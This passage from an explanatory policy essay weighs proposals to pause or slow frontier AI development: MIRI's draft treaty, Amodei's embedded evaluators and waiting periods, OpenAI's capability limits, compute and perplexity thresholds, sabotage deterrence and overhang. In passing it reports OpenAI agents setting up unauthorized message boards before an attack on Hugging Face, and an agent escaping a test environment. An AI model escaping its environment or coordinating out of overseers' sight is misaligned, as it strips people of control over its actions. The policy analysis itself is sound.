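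Amodei also wants talks with China. During them, he would keep export controls in place and have American companies continue at a slower pace. If China refused to agree, the United States would lose less of its lead than under Lifland's plan, but China would also have less reason to believe that the United States would stop.

### Making the race safer from inside

Anthropic answers the charge that it is part of the problem with what Amodei calls the "race to the top." He argues that a company that builds AI carefully and succeeds commercially puts pressure on its competitors to be careful too. Its safety methods spread once it publishes them, and its reputation attracts staff. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this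 a few times. He denies that the strategy is a sprint to finish a safe system before a careless rival finishes a dangerous one.

Some evidence suggests that this works. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy in 2023, and that California, New York and the European Union later began requiring companies to publish such documents. Those companies and governments might have done so anyway, but the timing fits Amodei's account. Anthropic also found that the policy had done little to create agreement about the risks, and that government action on safety had been slow.

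The practices that spread were also fairly cheap. Writing a safety framework costs a company far less than halting a training run, and Anthropic itself gave up its promise to halt. Mowshowitz reports outsiders asking why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Other developers could copy Anthropic's retreat just as they copied the safety practices. And if GLM-5.3's safeguards are as weak as Fasano and colleagues found, the race to the top had not made Zhipu careful enough by September 2026.

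Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field." Competitors try to beat a better model, whatever its developer intended. Critics think this harm outweighs the good example. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, says Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first," and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic went public the day after the statement appeared and raised more than $81 billion.

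The statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for a pause. It doesn't ask Anthropic to stop. Its signers include Soares and several leaders of groups that campaign for a pause, but also Guillaume Verdon (known online as Beff Jezos), a prominent advocate of faster AI progress. They agree that Anthropic's reputation for care is undeserved. This matters for the objection to a unilateral pause, because the public can accept "better us than them" as a developer's reason to continue only if it believes that developer is much safer than the others.

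Bengio made the most personal version of the criticism in an open letter (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*) that urged researchers to quit frontier AI companies. He wrote that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved, and asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to take part in an effort that might be bringing humanity closer to disaster. He granted that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

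Bengio rejects both the claim that America must beat China and each company's claim that it must beat the others, because he thinks none of the companies, and neither country, is prepared to build AI safely. If he's right, c is nearly as high as r, and the break-even rule favors stopping even when a rival is very likely to win. He says little about the case in which one developer is several times safer than the next. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to design safe AI as an alternative, and it wants to hire people like those he was addressing.

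The unilateral-pause objection applies to employees too. If the most safety-minded people leave a company, the ones who remain may be less careful. Whether a whole company should leave the race depends on what its presence does to the others. Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of finishing first with a 20% risk, and its rivals would otherwise finish first with a 50% risk. The total is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%

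If the company drops out, one of its rivals will certainly win. Its exit lowers the total risk only if the slower race makes those rivals at least 9 percentage points safer. If the company's good example was making them safer, its exit raises the total risk above 50%. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei and Bengio can each reasonably think the other's advice would make things worse.

A company can also slow down without leaving the race. In a footnote, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence, while doing less to speed up everyone else. It has begun to test this on a small scale. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has put off the first stage of training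 its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and its 14-day waiting period. One morning of trading proves little, but investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company.

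## What would a joint pause take, and how could it go wrong?

A joint pause is the main answer to the fear that careless competitors will overtake careful ones who pause, because all the serious competitors would stop at the same time. But each side would have to believe that the others had stopped, and somebody would have to deal with any side that hadn't.

### Three designs

The most detailed plan is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades.

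The plan Amodei published in September 2026 is milder. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The newest proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, 2026. They want AI labs to agree on limits on how capable a superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

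| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft treaty** | The size of training runs, and research that makes AI more capable | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| **Amodei's three steps** | The speed of progress | Evaluators who work inside each company | The evaluators report it, but any penalty has to wait for a law |
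| **Altman and Brockman's limits** | How capable models become | No answer yet | No answer yet |

MIRI proposes a moratorium, and Amodei proposes a slowdown. Altman and Brockman's proposal could turn into a pause, because a lab would have to stop at the limit until it had enough safeguards.

### What should the limit measure?

The draft treaty would regulate AI training runs by the computing power they use, measured in simple arithmetic steps. It would forbid runs of more than 10^24 steps and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely.

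Some existing models already exceed that ceiling. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 steps, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones that large. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

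Computing power is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to a model's ability. Each year, better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 steps today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. Some advances also come all at once, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which was worth about two years of such progress. So the treaty would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence, even though Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea." It would still allow narrow uses of AI, such as self-driving cars.

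OpenAI would rather measure the result. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a sentence. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call loss.

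A better training method immediately lowers a model's perplexity, but a limit on computing power doesn't account for such improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure for pacing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. Labs measure loss after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterward and teaches the model to solve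 scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant.

A lab near the limit could therefore end the first stage just short of it and use the computing power it saved on the second stage. Its official score would stay the same while its model became much better at, for example, breaking into computers. Google's accidental penalty on shortcut words failed in a similar way.

Kaplan's objection seems decisive against using perplexity as the only measure, but it is weaker against using perplexity alongside other measures, which Kaplan acknowledges is what Pachocki suggested.

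Amodei's waiting periods limit speed instead, which has a different weakness. A 90-day wait before a new model can help build its successor is valuable only if safety research gets far enough in that time, and the wait ends even if it doesn't.

### Who would notice a cheat?

AI chips are unusually easy to track. They are expensive and specialized, their supply chain runs through a few places, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips in those sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

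If each chip performs about 10^15 useful steps a second, 16 of them would need about two years to finish a forbidden run of 10^24 steps. If investigators had a 10% chance each month of discovering the project, it would have only about an 8% chance of staying hidden until it finished. But if better methods cut the computing power it needed to a ninth, the run would take less than three months, and the project would have about a 75% chance of staying hidden. So the limit on chips works much better if the limit on research works too. A cheater could also hide far more than 16 chips and finish sooner, but that would use more electricity and let more people in on the secret.

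Forbidden research is harder to detect than a forbidden data center. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. That plan looks weaker now than when they published it in November 2025, because recursive self-improvement is starting and interviews won't reveal much if AI agents are doing the research.

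Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI systems could automate AI research. They warned that once such a system exists, governments would need more invasive measures, because they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A government that adopted the treaty at the end of 2026 would probably need at least some of those measures.

Amodei's evaluators could see things a chip inspector would miss. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. At OpenAI, such an evaluator might have noticed the agents' unauthorized message boards before the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

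For now, though, companies invite these evaluators voluntarily and can withdraw the invitation or restrict what the evaluators see, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Amodei wants legislation to make the evaluators compulsory.

Inspections between countries could also expose secrets. An American inspector checking that a Chinese training run is legal might learn how it works, and a Chinese inspector could do the same in America. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty risks leaking sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead. To make the treaty acceptable to governments that distrust each other, they would let each country check the other without having to rely on a neutral body. Detecting hidden progress faster would also make restraint easier to sustain, since such progress can cause restraint to break down in the race models.

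### Punishment and sabotage

Catching a violator helps little unless the others can stop it in time. Under the draft treaty, member states would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording could cover cyberattacks and perhaps military strikes.

How quickly a violator could build a superintelligence depends largely on which chips still exist. The treaty would let people keep using existing chips, so a country that openly broke it might be able to build one quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But everyone would lose much of today's AI, and governments would be even less likely to sign. Scher and colleagues chose to allow existing chips as a compromise.

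Some people think threats could restrain a race to superintelligence without a treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data supplier Scale AI, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a great power would not let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, and would spy on the project, sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb its data centers. A country that expects this has much less to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

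The threat of sabotage is attractive because it does not depend on trust, and it gives a trailing country some protection against a leading country that refuses to negotiate. But sabotage could start a war. If each attack has a 5% chance of doing so, ten attacks have about a 40% chance of starting at least one. To reduce the danger of escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that countries make clear in advance how they would respond to various provocations and build data centers far from cities.

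Those steps would help, but nuclear deterrence would still have the advantage that everyone can recognize a nuclear strike on a city. It is much harder to tell a bid for world domination from an ordinary training run. A country might attack too early because it overestimated a rival's progress, or too late because the rival had hidden it. It might also mistake a bug in its own training run for sabotage and retaliate. Destroying a data center would also leave copies of the model elsewhere intact.

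The draft treaty does not remove this danger, because it also allows disruption as a last resort. But its published ceiling would let countries know beforehand what counted as a violation, and it would give them milder penalties to try first.

Amodei wants courts as well as regulators to hold AI companies to account. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and the worst kind of accident might leave no working courts to hear a case.

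Altman and Brockman's post is much vaguer. Constantin notes that it does not specify the first limit, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. It suggests only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

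That verdict is a little harsh, because OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. Constantin reports that when an agent got out of a test environment in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost." But Anthropic's old promise to pause was more specific than anything in the post, and Anthropic still dropped it. Labs are likely to loosen the limits they enforce on themselves whenever those limits put them at a disadvantage.

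### Where governments stand

The US government has so far endorsed checks on AI companies rather than limits on what they build. At the end of September 2026, Trump and six of the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting and that Washington was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

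The tone of the event did not suggest a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive, because the accord recommended something close to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Both can be right, because audits and evaluators would make a slowdown much easier to verify if anyone agreed to one, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves.

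The United States has also been more willing to talk with China about AI safety than to limit AI. Bessent has ruled out a pause, but in September the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, a danger that sabotage threats would increase. It wouldn't limit either country's AI development, but it would suit the start of the process that Scher and colleagues propose for reaching their treaty. The early stages of that process involve building confidence and sharing information.

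OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls on governments to adopt compatible national and international standards, common ways of measuring AI systems, and shared rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. Altman made a similar appeal to the UN Security Council that month. Any joint pause would need shared measurements, though a government could support them without intending to pause.

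Amodei supports three bills in Congress on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, all meant to restrain China: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Such controls could make a pause more or less likely. They slow China down, which gives American companies more room to be careful. The Chip Security Act would also require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, which treaty inspectors would need too. But the controls also give China less reason to trust the United States and more reason to build a supply chain that Americans can't track. Amodei's plan combines export controls with negotiations, and the better the controls work, the more China would probably want in return for an agreement.

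Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They expect it to appear if leaders understand the danger, since they think even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. That is optimistic, because Bessent's statement shows that a senior official can know about the danger and still worry more about losing to China. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes another treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its writers say they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration. A crisis may be the most realistic route to a treaty, and having a text ready could save months when one comes.

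### A jump when the pause ends

Even a pause that everyone observed could do harm. One worry is an overhang, in which chips and training methods pile up during the pause and developers use them to catch up quickly afterward. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, favored a worldwide pause in principle, as long as it also covered the production of AI chips and improvements in training methods. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs alone, because it could create an overhang.

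For example, suppose that each year the world's computing power doubles and better methods triple what developers can do with it. After a two-year pause on large training runs alone, developers would have 36 times as much effective computing power as when they stopped. They might then make two years' worth of progress in six months. If dangerous models were two years away when the pause began, they would arrive six months later than without it. But researchers would have spent the pause studying old models, and would then have only six months, instead of two years, with all the generations in between. If Amodei is right that researchers learn much more from stronger models, the delay would not be worth the lost time with those generations.

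The draft treaty avoids most of this by stopping the research too. In the example, only the chips would then accumulate, so the jump would be fourfold instead of 36-fold. Governments could shrink it further by raising the ceiling gradually, with safety tests at each level, so that nobody skips a generation.

A slowdown creates less overhang than a pause, because developers keep using new chips and methods as they appear. Altman and Brockman's design has a greater risk of overhang. If labs waited at a capability limit for several years while their data centers kept growing, removing the limit would have much the same effect as ending a pause.

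### Work that moves out of sight

Belrose warned that a pause would drive research underground or into countries with looser rules. This danger is greatest when one company or country pauses alone, but a joint pause does not eliminate it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed treaty therefore includes export controls and penalties for countries that refuse to join.

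A secret project would also be more dangerous than the public ones it replaced. It could not invite outside evaluators, publish its safety problems or hire freely. Say that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, that a successful joint pause would reduce it to 8%, and that a secret project would carry a 60% risk. If there is a 15% chance that such a project finishes first, the total risk with the pause is

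0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 8% ≈ 16%

That is about half the risk of racing. The pause would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of a secret project finishing first rose above about 42%. So displacement can make a joint pause considerably less valuable, but the pause is still worthwhile if inspectors catch most large projects. If they catch hardly any, Belrose's conclusion is correct.

A slowdown would also push some AI work abroad or into illegal projects, but less than a pause would. A researcher who can keep working legally, if somewhat more slowly, has much less reason to move abroad, and an investor has less reason to fund an illegal data center. A country outside the agreement would still gain on those inside it, but more slowly than during a pause.

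### A pause that never ends

Critics also worry that a joint pause would last too long. In *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that governments might keep a pause in place far longer than its supporters intended. The world would then go without the benefits of advanced AI, and enforcing the pause could require severe and growing government control as technology improved.

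MIRI's figures support the last point. If methods kept improving threefold every year for a decade, a training run that takes 10^24 operations today would need about one 60,000th as many. A home computer with a good graphics card could then finish it in about two days. The trend may not last that long, but even half of it would make a pause harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research. A long pause therefore requires close supervision of either a few thousand researchers now or a very large part of the population later.

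The draft treaty contains conditions for ending the pause. They might include a record of alignment researchers solving the problems they set out to solve over several years, a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. These conditions are sensible, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could nearly always claim that the record was too short or the consensus too weak. Extending the pause unnecessarily could also lead to many deaths.

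An expiry date would put the burden on those who want to continue the pause, but the length of each term matters. Suppose governments have a 90% chance of renewing the treaty each time. With one-year terms, it has about a 14% chance of lasting 20 years, because it has to be renewed 19 times. With five-year terms, it needs only three renewals, and the chance is about 73%. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades would want long terms, while someone who fears Barnett's scenario would want short ones.

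This problem is much smaller for a slowdown. If governments kept a 90-day waiting period for longer than necessary, new medicines would still arrive, but later.

### Who controls the chips, and who stays ahead

To enforce the draft treaty, governments would gather AI chips into monitored sites, inspect training runs and track researchers. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge. A leader could use these powers to silence critics or to deny computing power to a weaker country.

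Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology, and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research. They also argue that narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse.

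The reply assumes that the superintelligence would obey someone, which MIRI considers very unlikely. Someone who agrees with MIRI about alignment should instead compare the treaty's risk of tyranny with the risk of extinction. But the reply works well against the people most likely to oppose the treaty, those who expect alignment to succeed, because they have the most reason to worry about which ten people end up in charge.

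Amodei's plan would concentrate much less power in governments, since an evaluator can report a company but can't switch off its chips. However, it raises more suspicion about the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulations that benefit itself. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly also look a lot like a cartel, even if their reasons are good, and Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

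Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on what it limits, not on an executive's motives, and the three designs limit different things. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models but forbid anyone to train new ones above the ceiling. Companies that had already trained large models would own products that no newcomer could legally match.

A waiting period roughly preserves the companies' positions. If every company has to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, one that is six months ahead can expect to stay about six months ahead. A limit on capability instead lets the others catch up. After a year at the limit, the leader would have lost its six-month advantage, and all the companies would start from the same place when the limit rose. That is better for competition, but it could produce the closest and most dangerous race yet unless the same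 agreement controlled how fast they could advance afterward.
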